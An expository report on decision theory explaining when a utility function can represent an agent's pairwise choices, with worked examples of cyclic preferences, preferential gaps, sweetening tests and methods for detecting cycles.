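# Cyclic and Missing Preferences as Counterexamples to Utility Representation

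## What it means for a utility function to represent choices

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might face. It represents the agent's choices if, when offered any two options, the agent always picks the one with the higher number. Economists use utility functions routinely, and a single list of numbers is far easier to work with than a separate record of the choice from every pair. However, some very simple agents have settled habits of choice but no utility function. Examples include an algorithm that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and an algorithm that never chooses between two particular options, even after one of them is slightly improved. For a utility function to represent choices over a finite set of options, those choices must satisfy two conditions, completeness and transitivity.

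*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) points out that describing a person by a utility function implies only that her preferences could have come from one, not that she consults one when she decides. The book's model of preference also leaves out intensity, so it can express "I prefer A to B" but not "I like A much better than B".

### From an algorithm to a relation

A pairwise decision algorithm is a procedure that takes two options and returns one or neither of them. For example, a program might compare two flats by rent and return the cheaper one, or neither if the rents are the same.

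Osborne and Rubinstein start with a questionnaire in which a person says, for every pair of alternatives, whether she prefers the first, prefers the second, or finds them equally desirable. They record all the answers in one relation, weak preference, written X ≽ Y and read "X is at least as preferred as Y". One relation is enough because X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X can each hold or fail, which gives four cases. The questionnaire allows three of them and excludes the case where neither holds.

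| X ≽ Y | Y ≽ X | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | fails | strict preference, X ≻ Y | the rent program, when X is the cheaper flat |
| fails | holds | strict preference, Y ≻ X | the rent program, when Y is the cheaper flat |
| holds | holds | indifference, X ~ Y | the rent program, on two flats with equal rents |
| fails | fails | preferential gap | a parent who ranks holidays only where both children agree, on two holidays about which they disagree |

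When an algorithm choosing between X and Y returns X, we record X ≻ Y. When it returns neither, it is less clear what to record. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, treats any absence of strict preference as indifference, whether the person sees no real difference between the options, is unsure which she prefers, or regards them as incomparable. Gorno and Monteiro (2026), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, separate incomparability from indifference, a distinction that matters for the rest of this report.

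A single output of "neither" cannot show whether X and Y are tied or there is a gap between them. The textbook chapter *Transitivity and Completeness* argues that if an agent sometimes takes X and sometimes takes Y, the natural inference is indifference, and that it is unclear what behavioural test for a gap would avoid the same inference. The algorithm's outputs on other pairs help. If X ~ Y and the relation is transitive (defined below), then any option strictly preferred to X is also strictly preferred to Y. Suppose Z ≻ X. Then Z ≽ X and X ≽ Y, so Z ≽ Y. If Y ≽ Z also held, X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z would give X ≽ Z, which contradicts Z ≻ X. Where an algorithm's outputs break this pattern, one can either record a gap between X and Y or record a tie and give up transitivity.

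A relation is *complete* if X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both, for every pair of options X and Y. The rent program's relation is complete because, for any two rents, either one is lower or they are equal. The parent's relation is not complete. X and Y can be the same option, so X ≽ X always holds in a complete relation.

A relation is *transitive* if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z imply X ≽ Z. For example, if flat A costs no more than flat B, and B costs no more than flat C, then A costs no more than C. Many ordinary relations are not transitive, such as "is a neighbor of", which Osborne and Rubinstein mention.

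Finally, a *utility representation* of ≽ is a function u from options to real numbers such that X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). For the rent program, u(X) = minus the rent of X is one such function. Because the condition holds in both directions, we can recover the whole relation from the numbers. A higher number means strict preference, and equal numbers mean indifference. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so a utility function cannot represent a gap.

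### Both axioms are necessary

Suppose a function u represents ≽. For any two options X and Y, u(X) and u(Y) are real numbers, so u(X) ≥ u(Y) or u(Y) ≥ u(X). Because u represents ≽, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Therefore ≽ is complete.

Suppose X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z. Then u(X) ≥ u(Y) and u(Y) ≥ u(Z), so u(X) ≥ u(Z), because ≥ is transitive on the real numbers. Hence X ≽ Z, and the relation is transitive.

The order of the real numbers is complete and transitive, so any preference relation that matches it must be too. The argument doesn't depend on what the options are or how many there are. Fishburn, who starts from strict preference and combines the two axioms into a single condition called a weak order, states that without it no representation exists, whatever the size of the set. Even among a million options, one missing comparison or one triple that violates transitivity therefore rules out every candidate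 for u.

### On a finite set they are also sufficient

Conversely, if there are finitely many options and ≽ is complete and transitive, then a utility function represents ≽. One such function sets u(X) to the number of options Y with X ≽ Y, including X itself.

One direction needs only transitivity. If X ≽ Y, then every option Z with Y ≽ Z also satisfies X ≽ Z. Every option counted in u(Y) is therefore also counted in u(X), so u(X) ≥ u(Y).

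For the other direction, suppose X ≽ Y fails. Then Y ≽ X holds by completeness, so by the argument just given, everything counted for X is also counted for Y. Y itself is counted for Y, since Y ≽ Y holds by completeness, but not for X, since X ≽ Y fails by assumption. So u(Y) is larger than u(X) by at least one, and u(X) ≥ u(Y) fails. This last step relies on finiteness, because an extra option guarantees a larger count only when the counts are finite.

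In an example with four flats, A rents for 700, B and C for 900 each, and D for 1,200. The rent program ranks them A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D, with B and C tied. A is at least as good as all four flats, B and C are each at least as good as B, C and D, and D is at least as good as only itself. The number of flats that each one is at least as good as is therefore 4 for A, 3 for B and C, and 1 for D.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove the same theorem differently. They remove the least preferred options from the set, then the least preferred of those that remain, and so on, and let the utility of an option be the stage at which it leaves. On the four flats D goes first, B and C go together at the second stage, and A goes third. They also give an example with this same ranking and a deliberately odd-looking set of utilities. All of these functions represent the rent program's choices equally well:

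| Flat | Counting | Removal in stages | Minus the rent | Osborne and Rubinstein's odd numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | −700 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | −900 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −900 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | −1,200 | −17 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If u represents ≽ and f is any increasing function, then f(u(X)) ≥ f(u(Y)) exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y), so f applied to u also represents ≽. For example, tripling the counts and subtracting 7 turns 4, 3, 3, 1 into 5, 2, 2, −4, which represents the same choices. The distances between the numbers therefore have no meaning. By counting, the step from D up to B is twice the step from B up to A. By stages, the two steps are equal. With the equally valid utilities 10, 1, 1, 0, the step from B to A is nine times the other. We can't conclude from any of these columns that the program "cares more" about one difference than another, because the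 choices contain no such information.

Osborne and Rubinstein give a larger example, a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a visitor who wants above all to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because, as in the ordering of words in a dictionary, the first criterion decides and the next only breaks ties. If r is the row counted from the screen and c is the column counted from the left, the function 50r − c + 1 represents her preferences and gives the 2,000 seats the utilities 1 to 2,000. Moving back one row adds 50, while changing columns changes the utility by at most 49, so a better column never makes up for sitting a row closer to the screen.

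The theorem also extends to some infinite sets. Counting the options below each one may fail in an infinite set, since there can be infinitely many below each, but Fishburn shows that completeness and transitivity still suffice if the options are countable, meaning that one can list them as first, second, third and so on. (It is enough if the groups of mutually indifferent options are countable.) The construction assigns utilities to the groups in list order. The first group gets 0. The m-th group gets m if it is preferred to every earlier group, −m if every earlier group is preferred to it, and otherwise a fraction strictly between the utilities of its nearest neighbours above and below among the earlier groups. Such a fraction always exists because there is one between any two different numbers.

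### Where the two axioms stop being enough

In the next example, a square replaces the cinema, and the options are all pairs (s, t) of real numbers between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the pair with the larger first coordinate or, if the first coordinates are equal, the pair with the larger second coordinate. These preferences are complete, since any two different points differ in at least one coordinate, and transitive for the same reason that alphabetical order is. Yet no utility function represents them. Giving the first coordinate a fixed weight, like the 50 used for the cinema, no longer works. Two different rows of a cinema are at least one row apart, but the first coordinates of two points in the square can be arbitrarily close. For any fixed weight, some points are so close in the first coordinate that the difference in the second outweighs it.

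That argument rules out only one kind of formula. Osborne and Rubinstein credit the general proof to a footnote in a 1954 paper by the economist Gerard Debreu. The version here follows Gorno and Monteiro. Suppose that u did represent these preferences. For each number s between 0 and 1, the agent prefers (s, 1) to (s, 0), so u(s, 1) > u(s, 0), and there is a non-empty open interval I(s) of real numbers between the two utilities. If s < s′, the agent prefers (s′, 0) to (s, 1), because the first coordinate decides. So u(s′, 0) > u(s, 1), and the whole of I(s′) lies above the whole of I(s). Each interval contains a rational number, a ratio of whole numbers, and these rational numbers are all different because no two intervals overlap. There would then be at least as many rational numbers as real numbers between 0 and 1. Georg Cantor proved that this is impossible, because the rationals are countable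 and the reals in an interval are not.

The proof uses only the top and bottom edges of the square, so Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, let the first criterion range over all real numbers but give the second just two values. Two criteria are not essential either. In Fishburn's example, the options are the numbers from −1 to 1, and the agent prefers whichever is further from zero, or the positive one if they are equally far. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticizes finance textbooks for presenting comparability (another name for completeness) and transitivity as sufficient on their own for a utility function to exist, and notes that this claim fails even with a single good.

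Debreu found that a complete and transitive relation has a utility function exactly when there is a countable set S of options such that, whenever X ≻ Y, some Z in S satisfies X ≽ Z ≽ Y. Roughly, countably many options must be enough to separate every strictly ranked pair. Any finite or countable set of options meets the condition, with S as the whole set. So do the real numbers under "more is better", with the rationals as S. The square fails the condition because any option that separates (s, 1) from (s, 0) must itself have first coordinate s, so S would need a different member for each of the uncountably many values of s. Gorno and Monteiro observe that some authors ask for X ≻ Z ≻ Y instead, which is too strong. With just two options, one preferred to the other, nothing lies strictly between them, yet the numbers 1 and 0 represent the preference.

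Fishburn concedes that the density condition has no simple intuitive interpretation, and it is fair to see it as a technical requirement about how many levels of preference the real line can hold. It does not matter for an algorithm that deals with only three or four options. If such an algorithm has no utility function, its preferences must violate completeness or transitivity.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

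Readers who know utility from economics or game theory will probably have met it in a stronger form, in which an agent maximises *expected* utility. The options there are lotteries, which yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that rests, in its usual modern statement, on four axioms:

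1. Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is some probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
4. Independence: for any lottery N and any probability p above zero, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u on outcomes. This u is much less arbitrary than the utilities in the table of flats, because we can change only its zero point and its unit. Suppose an agent ranks the flats as before and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of D. If u(A) = 1 and u(D) = 0, then u(B) must be 3/4, so the distances between the numbers now reflect the agent's choices. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists. It therefore rules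 out lexicographic preferences over lotteries, in which no gain on a later criterion, however likely, makes up for the slightest loss on the first.

Continuity and independence make sense only for options that can be combined into lotteries. Completeness and transitivity do not depend on lotteries, so they also apply to choices between flats or cinema seats, and an algorithm can violate either one without facing a risky choice.

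## An algorithm that chooses in a circle

A program receives two options at a time and returns one of them. It returns A when given A and B, B when given B and C, and C when given C and A. Someone resets it before each question, so no answer can depend on an earlier one. Its answers give the preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A.

This relation is complete because the program answers every question about two different options, and we can stipulate that each option is at least as preferred as itself. It is not transitive. Since A ≽ B and B ≽ C, transitivity would require A ≽ C, but C ≻ A rules this out.

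Suppose a utility function u represented these choices. Then u(A) > u(B), because the program returns A from A and B. Likewise, u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A). Together, these give u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so u(A) would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

A less demanding kind of function is also impossible here. A *one-way utility*, which economists call a Richter-Peleg representation, gives preferred options higher numbers and indifferent options equal numbers, but the preferences need not be recoverable from those numbers. For the parent who ranks holidays only where both children agree, the sum of the children's ratings is a one-way utility. If both children rate X above Y, then X has the higher sum, but a higher sum doesn't show that both children rated X higher. The proof above uses only the fact that preferred options get higher numbers, so it rules out a one-way utility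 too. Gorno and Monteiro use the same three-option circle as an example of a relation with no such utility.

Nor would it help to replace the real numbers with a richer scale. That works for the lexicographic preferences on the square, which pairs of numbers in dictionary order represent perfectly well. For the circle, any scale fails if "higher than" is transitive on it and nothing is higher than itself. We could ask only that preferred options never get *lower* numbers, but then u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C) ≥ u(A) forces all three numbers to be equal, and the function contains no information about the choices. (Some people reply that the program does have a utility function if we describe its options differently, which means changing the set of options.)

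### Where circles come from

Fairly sensible rules can produce a circle of preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not one. The drinker prefers the sweeter of two cups if they can taste the difference, and otherwise prefers the one with less sugar, to keep their intake down. Let A, B and C be cups with one, two and three lumps. The drinker prefers A to B and B to C, because the cups in each pair taste the same and the first has less sugar, but prefers C to A because C tastes sweeter.

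Gustafsson also mentions a program-like rule for dice: prefer whichever of two dice is more likely to win. Take three dice with these faces, each number appearing twice:

- A: 2, 4, 9
- B: 1, 6, 8
- C: 3, 5, 7

A rolls higher than B with probability 5/9, since a 9 always wins and a 2 or a 4 wins only against a 1. B rolls higher than C with the same probability, and so does C against A. The rule's choices therefore form a circle, even though the choice for each pair is correct.

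The oldest source is majority voting. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, give the standard example, in which three voters rank three alternatives:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Bottom | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter has a utility function, such as 3, 2, 1 from top to bottom, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function represents them. The problem extends beyond majority voting. Livson and Prokopenko consider rules that accept any set of rankings, follow unanimous strict preferences, decide each pair only from how the voters rank that pair, and let no single voter dictate the result. They prove that with three or more alternatives, every such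 rule produces a cycle through all of the alternatives for some set of rankings.

### Choosing from all three

X *beats* Y when X ≻ Y, and an option is *maximal* if no other available option beats it. Given A, B and C together, the circular program has no maximal option, because C beats A, A beats B and B beats C. A rule that permits only maximal options, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, therefore permits nothing. This can't happen with a utility function on a finite menu, because some option always has the highest utility.

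The pairwise choices don't determine what to pick from all three options. We could write three programs that agree with the circle on every pair but return A, B and C respectively from the full menu. None of them would behave like a utility maximiser. Suppose a program returns A from all three. If we remove B, it has to return C, so removing an option it hadn't chosen changes its choice. For a utility maximiser, the option with the highest number on a large menu still has the highest number on any smaller menu that includes it.

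A cycle doesn't always prevent a choice, though. Livson and Prokopenko point out that when three alternatives form a cycle, another alternative may still beat all of them. If A, B and C form a cycle and D beats each of them, D is the obvious choice from all four, although there is still no utility function for the whole set.

One natural way to extend a pairwise program to three options is to compare two of them, then compare the winner with the third. There are three possible starting pairs.

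| Starting pair | Winner | Next comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A and C | C |
| B and C | B | B and A | A |
| C and A | C | C and B | B |

The final choice is always the option left out of the first comparison, because it beats whichever option wins that comparison. So whoever sets the order decides the outcome. In the voting example, this would be the person who draws up the agenda. With a strict ranking of three options, the order makes no difference, since the top option wins whenever it is compared.

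The procedure above stops after two comparisons. If we instead told it to stop only when nothing on the menu beats the current winner, it would run forever, replacing A with C, C with B, B with A, and so on. (Money-pump arguments start from this pattern and attach a price to one or more of the swaps.)

Some rules do permit a choice. Gustafsson uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which comes from work by the political scientist Thomas Schwartz. An option Y *covers* an option X if Y beats both X and everything that X beats. The rule permits an option exactly when no available option covers it. In the circle, A beats B, but A doesn't cover B because B beats C and A does not. By the same reasoning, B doesn't cover C, and C doesn't cover A. The rule therefore permits all three options, and the program still needs some way to pick among them.

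The rule always permits something on a finite menu. If Z covers Y and Y covers X, then Z covers X, because Z beats everything Y beats, which includes X and everything X beats. Two options can't cover each other, because each would have to beat the other. Covering therefore has no cycles, even where beating does. If we keep moving from an option to one that covers it, we eventually reach an option that nothing covers.

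The rule is more informative on larger menus. Let A− be a *souring* of A, a version that is slightly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, such as A with a small fee. Suppose that A beats A−, A− still beats B, and C beats A−. From A, A−, B and C, the rule permits everything except A−, which it excludes because A beats it and also beats B, the only option that A− beats. Gustafsson contrasts this with an earlier rule of Schwartz's, which permits every member of the smallest groups of options that nothing outside the group beats. Here A beats A−, A− beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the only such group is the whole menu, and the earlier rule permits A− even though A is available. This seems like a good reason to prefer the Uncovered-Choice Rule, but it relies on a view of what makes a choice sensible, which we can't derive from the program's answers to pairs.

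### Cycles with ties in them

The circle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A is a *strict cycle*, because every step in it is a strict preference. In a *weak cycle*, some of the steps are indifferences, but at least one is strict. With three options there are two kinds:

- A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A
- A ≻ B ~ C ~ A

Neither has a utility function. The first would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) = u(A), and the second would need u(A) > u(B) = u(C) = u(A), so both again make u(A) greater than itself. Both chains use only the conditions that a one-way utility must satisfy, so a single strict step in the cycle is enough to rule out a one-way utility too.

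A relation is *acyclic* if it has no strict cycles. It is *strongly acyclic*, or Suzumura consistent, if no chain of weak preferences that returns to its start contains a strict preference. Every strongly acyclic relation is acyclic, but the converse fails. Gustafsson gives a version of the coffee example in which the drinker cares only about taste. Let A, B and C be cups with one, two and three lumps. A tastes the same as B, and B the same as C, but C tastes better than A. So A ~ B, B ~ C and C ≻ A. The relation is acyclic because a single strict preference cannot form a strict cycle. But it is not strongly acyclic, because the last step of the chain A ≽ B ≽ C ≽ A is strict. Gorno and Monteiro use a relation with exactly this structure to separate the two conditions.

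This drinker has no trouble choosing from all three cups. Nothing beats B or C, so both are maximal. In general, acyclicity is what guarantees a maximal option on every finite menu, while a one-way utility requires strong acyclicity. The reason for the second requirement is that, along a chain of weak preferences, the numbers can stay level or fall but never rise. If they fall at a strict step, the chain can't get back to the number it started from. (Indifference that fails to carry over from one pair to the next, as it does here, is the subject of the theory of semiorders.)

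If the agent answers every question, possibly with a tie, then transitivity and strong acyclicity are equivalent. Suppose transitivity fails, so X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z hold but X ≽ Z does not. By completeness, Z ≻ X, which closes a cycle with a strict step. Conversely, if transitivity holds, any chain of weak preferences from X to Z implies X ≽ Z. This rules out Z ≻ X, so no cycle can contain a strict step.

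This equivalence can fail when some comparisons are missing. In an example from Gorno and Monteiro, an agent prefers A to B and B to C but does not compare A with C. Transitivity fails because A ≽ C is missing, but there is no cycle, and assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C gives a one-way utility.

### Finding a cycle

Suppose a program ranks one option strictly above the other in every pair from a long list. A cycle might pass through dozens of options, but any cycle implies a cycle of three, so checking every set of three options is enough to detect one.

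To see why, suppose a cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ … ≻ A has more than three options, and the program is asked to choose between A and C. If it returns C, then A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A is a cycle of three. If it returns A, dropping B leaves a cycle with one option fewer. Repeating this step must eventually produce a cycle of three. So it is enough to check every triple, of which there are 10 for five options and 161,700 for a hundred.

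We can also count the cyclic triples without checking each one. Every triple has a top option, one that beats the other two, unless the triple is cyclic. An option that beats w others is the top option in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so we add up these numbers for all the options and subtract the sum from the total number of triples to get the number of cyclic ones. For example, if five options stand in a ring and each beats the next two clockwise, then each has two wins and is the top option in one triple. Five of the ten triples therefore have a top option, and the other five are cyclic.

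When ties are allowed, checking triples still detects every failure of transitivity, as long as we also count weak cycles. For example, suppose that A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, with A ~ C and B ~ D. No three of these options form a strict cycle, but A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A is a weak one. Livson and Prokopenko give a simple test for a single triple. It amounts to going from A to B, B to C and C back to A, and marking each step as a preference for the earlier option, a preference for the later option, or a tie. The answers are transitive exactly when all three steps are ties or when both directions of preference occur.

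When some pairs are unanswered, checking triples is no longer enough to rule out cycles. Suppose again that A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, but the program returns neither option when offered A and C or B and D, and we record both pairs as gaps. Every triple then contains an unanswered pair, so no triple forms a cycle, but the four options together form a strict cycle.

A different procedure finds strict cycles in any finite relation, with or without gaps. It repeatedly removes an option that no remaining option beats, until there are no such options left. If this removes every option, there was no strict cycle, because each option in a cycle is beaten by another in the cycle, so none of them could be removed first. If some options remain, each is beaten by another remaining option. We can then start from any of them and keep moving to a remaining option that beats the current one. Since there are finitely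 many options, we must return to one we have already visited, which gives a strict cycle. This also proves that acyclicity guarantees a maximal option on every finite menu.

We can also test for weak cycles by checking, for each strict preference X ≻ Y, whether a chain of weak preferences leads from Y back to X. Gorno and Monteiro state an equivalent test, which adds every weak preference that a chain implies and then checks whether each strict preference is still strict. For the drinker who cares only about taste, A ~ B ~ C implies A ≽ C. Adding A ≽ C turns C ≻ A into a tie, so the relation fails the test.

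### How many patterns are cyclic

Three options make three pairs, and a strict preference within each pair gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Livson and Prokopenko list all of them. Six are rankings, one for each order of the three options, and the other two are the circle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and its reverse. If we allow ties, there are 27 patterns, of which 13 are transitive. The other 14 are the two strict cycles, six weak cycles with one tie, and six with two.

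A set of n options has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If only strict answers are allowed, each additional pair doubles the number of possible patterns, while the number of transitive patterns is n!, the number of ways to order the options.

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Share transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
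| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 9.7 million |

The last column shows the chance that a program has a utility function if it tosses a fair coin for each pair and then sticks to the results. Most real procedures don't work like coin tosses. A program that computes one score for each option and compares the scores gives transitive answers for any number of options, but one that applies a separate rule to each pair may not.

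## An algorithm that never chooses between two options

Someone asks a program to choose between two flats, A and B, and it returns neither, however often they repeat the question. Several quite different programs would behave this way.

The rent program never chooses between two flats with the same rent. It compares only rent, so it returns neither.

Suppose a program compares two flats on rent and commute, and returns one only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. Flat A costs 900 and is 20 minutes from work, while flat B costs 700 and is 45 minutes away. Each is better on one count, so the program returns neither, and we can describe it as having a preferential gap. People may have gaps for a similar reason. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, suggests that gaps can arise when someone regards several utility functions as reasonable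 and those functions conflict.

Alternatively, the program might already hold one of the flats and swap it only for a flat it strictly prefers. "Neither" then means that it keeps the flat it has. The economist Truman Bewley made this rule, which he called inertia, part of his 1986 theory of choice under uncertainty. The rule may also describe people. Behavioural economists usually explain our tendency to stick with what we have by assuming that a person's preferences change with her possessions, but Mandler (2004) argues that unchanging preferences with gaps can explain it as well. *Choices without preferences* (2025) extends this kind of explanation to the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. We can't infer a gap from inertia, though, since an agent with a tie could also keep what it has.

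Finally, the program may not be built to answer the question, as when the rent program receives a flat with no listed rent. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) uses a notion of assessability to set such cases aside. The square root of two is not as tall as anything, even itself, so it is no exception to the rule that of two things with different heights, one is taller. Similarly, if a program never ranks a flat above or below anything, it may be better to exclude that flat from the options than to record a gap. The case is different when nobody has yet asked the program to compare two options. Gustafsson compares preferences to a calculator, which stores no table of sums but can add any two numbers it receives. On this view, completeness requires a procedure that would rank any two options, not a stored list of rankings.

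### Two options are not enough

If A and B are the only options, a utility function fits the program's behaviour whichever of these explanations is correct. If we set u(A) = u(B) = 0, neither option has higher utility, so the function correctly predicts that the program returns neither. If we recorded the result as a preference gap, that would rule this function out, but a single "neither" doesn't force us to record it that way.

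Adding options doesn't necessarily change this. If a program returned "neither" for every pair among a thousand options, it would still have a utility function, which assigns zero to all of them. More generally, Gustafsson imagines an agent whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory and relabels all of its ties as gaps. The agent now violates completeness, but it acts exactly as before and is no easier to exploit. Unless gaps differ from ties in some other way, whether an agent satisfies completeness makes no practical difference.

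Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, finds that behaviour can distinguish indifference from incompleteness in sequences of trades, but not in one-shot choices. We need at least one more option to see the difference.

### Adding a slightly better option

A *sweetening* of A, written A+, is a version of A that is slightly better in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Let A+ be flat A with the rent reduced from 900 to 880. The cautious program now gives these outputs:

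- from A+ and A, it returns A+
- from A and B, it returns neither
- from A+ and B, it returns neither

The last output follows because A+ still costs more than B and is still closer to work.

No utility function fits all three outputs. Suppose that u did, so that the program returns the option with the higher utility and returns neither when the utilities are equal. Given A and B, the program returns neither, so u(A) = u(B). Given A+ and B, it also returns neither, so u(A+) = u(B). Therefore u(A+) = u(A). But given A+ and A, it returns A+, so u(A+) > u(A), which is a contradiction.

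The proof doesn't depend on what "neither" means, but which axiom fails depends on how we record it. The algorithm chooses neither option in two pairs, and we can record each pair as a tie or a missing preference.

| A and B | A+ and B | Complete? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| tie | tie | yes | no: A ≽ B and B ≽ A+, but not A ≽ A+ |
| gap | gap | no | yes |
| tie | gap | no | no: A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, but not A+ ≽ B |
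| gap | tie | no | no: B ≽ A+ and A+ ≽ A, but not B ≽ A |

If we record both pairs as ties, the result is A+ ≻ A ~ B ~ A+, one of the weak cycles from the previous section. If we record both as gaps, the only preference between different options is A+ ≻ A, so no chain of preferences could violate transitivity. Recording one pair as a tie and the other as a gap is worse than either, because it violates both transitivity and completeness.

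This gives a reason to record gaps here. The cautious program's choices follow a clear rule, and the rule is transitive: if one flat is at least as good as a second on both counts, and the second is at least as good as a third on both, then the first is at least as good as the third on both. Recording ties would make a consistent rule look inconsistent. (Several utility functions together, one for rent and one for commute, do represent this program.)

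### Telling a gap from a tie

The example suggests a way to tell a tie from a gap when a program returns neither of two options, which is to slightly improve one option and run the program again. If the options were tied and the program's preferences are transitive, it must now return the improved option. If it still returns neither, there was a gap.

Gustafsson states the idea in terms of sourings, which are slightly worse versions of an option. His condition of *Weak Insensitivity to Souring* requires that, if there is a gap between two options X and Y, at least one of them can get slightly worse without closing the gap. Either there is a souring X− with X ≻ X− and a gap between X− and Y, or there is a souring Y− with Y ≻ Y− and a gap between Y− and X.

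Gustafsson treats this condition as a stipulation about what counts as a gap. Someone might object that there could be a gap that any souring of either option would close. He replies that, for his purposes, we can treat such a case as indifference, because all he needs from indifference is that any souring breaks it.

Weak Insensitivity guarantees a suitable souring of X or Y, but not necessarily of both. Gustafsson therefore adds *Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity*, the condition that if a gap remains after some souring of X, it also remains after some souring of Y. Together, the two conditions imply *Strong Insensitivity to Souring*: whenever there is a gap between X and Y, there is a souring X− with X ≻ X− and a gap between X− and Y. The proof starts from the souring that the weak condition guarantees. If it is a souring of X, the result is immediate. If it is a souring of Y, symmetry guarantees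 a suitable souring of X.

Gustafsson counts symmetry as a substantive requirement of rationality because a gap reflects some perplexity about how two options compare. If this perplexity can persist when one option gets slightly worse, he argues, it should also be able to persist when the other does. That seems plausible for people, but programs can violate it. Suppose a program gives each option one score from 0 to 100 and another that is either 0 or 1, and returns an option only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Let X score (50, 0) and Y score (0, 1). Lowering X to (49, 0) leaves the gap in place. But the only way to make Y worse is to lower it to (0, 0), and the program then returns X. The asymmetry disappears if we can attach a small fee to either option and the program counts fees as a separate criterion, so the asymmetry comes from the limited ways in which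 these options can vary.

The coffee drinker who cares only about taste poses a more serious difficulty for the sweetening test. This drinker's choices match the cautious program's three outputs, with the one-lump cup as A, the three-lump cup as A+ and the two-lump cup as B. Yet it seems more natural to say that the drinker can't taste a one-lump difference than that the cups are hard to compare.

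A second sweetening can separate the two explanations. Suppose a program scores every option and, when offered two, returns the higher-scoring one only if the scores differ by more than a threshold t. It returns neither when offered A and B, but it returns A+ over A, and A++, which is sweetened again, over A+. Then A++ scores more than 2t above A. Since B scores at most t above A, A++ scores more than t above B, and the program must return A++ when offered A++ and B. So a threshold on a single scale can explain why a program returns neither when offered A+ and B, but not why it would still return neither when offered A++ and B.

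The cautious program needs a much larger rent cut before it chooses between A and B. If we keep cutting A's rent by 20, the program picks each version over the one before, but it doesn't pick any of the versions from 880 down to 720 over B. At 700, A costs the same as B and is closer to work, so the program returns A. No single threshold can explain why the program detects nine improvements in a row but still doesn't choose between A and B.

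Trades provide another test. Suppose an agent will swap any option for another whenever it has no strict preference between them. Starting with A+, the cautious program would swap it for B and then swap B for A, which it ranks below A+. With ties and transitive preferences this couldn't happen, because every swap would leave the agent with something just as good as before. This is the distinction that Mandler draws: sequences of trades between indifferent options never lead to an inferior outcome, but trades where the agent has no preference judgment can. An agent that follows Bewley's inertia would refuse both swaps. (Whether someone can exploit agents with gaps is a separate question, which turns on how they plan ahead.)

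### Forcing an answer

Many real choices don't allow "neither". Someone who has to move out by Friday needs to take one of the flats. If we require the cautious program to always return an option, but keep the choices it already makes, it still returns A+ from A+ and A. It can return either option from each of the other two pairs, which gives four possibilities.

| From A and B | From A+ and B | Resulting pattern |
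|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | A+ ≻ A ≻ B |
| B | B | B ≻ A+ ≻ A |
| B | A+ | A+ ≻ B ≻ A |
| A | B | A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A+ |

The last pattern is a strict cycle. An observer who saw only these answers would record circular preferences like those in the previous section, although the program had no cycle before we forced it to answer.

If the program tosses a fair coin for each hard pair and sticks to the results, it forms a cycle with probability 1/4. More sweetenings make a cycle much more likely. The cautious program can't compare B with any of the ten versions of A that cost 900, 880 and so on down to 720. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible results, but only 11 are transitive, one for each place B could take in the ranking of the ten versions. A coin-tossing program's choices would therefore be transitive only about 1% of the time.

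Coin tosses are an extreme case, and a program that is forced to choose can easily avoid cycles. If it always returns the cheaper flat when it would otherwise return neither, it ranks flats by rent and uses the commute to break ties. There is always some way to fill the gaps in a reflexive and transitive relation without creating a cycle, by a classical result that Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, call Szpilrajn's theorem.

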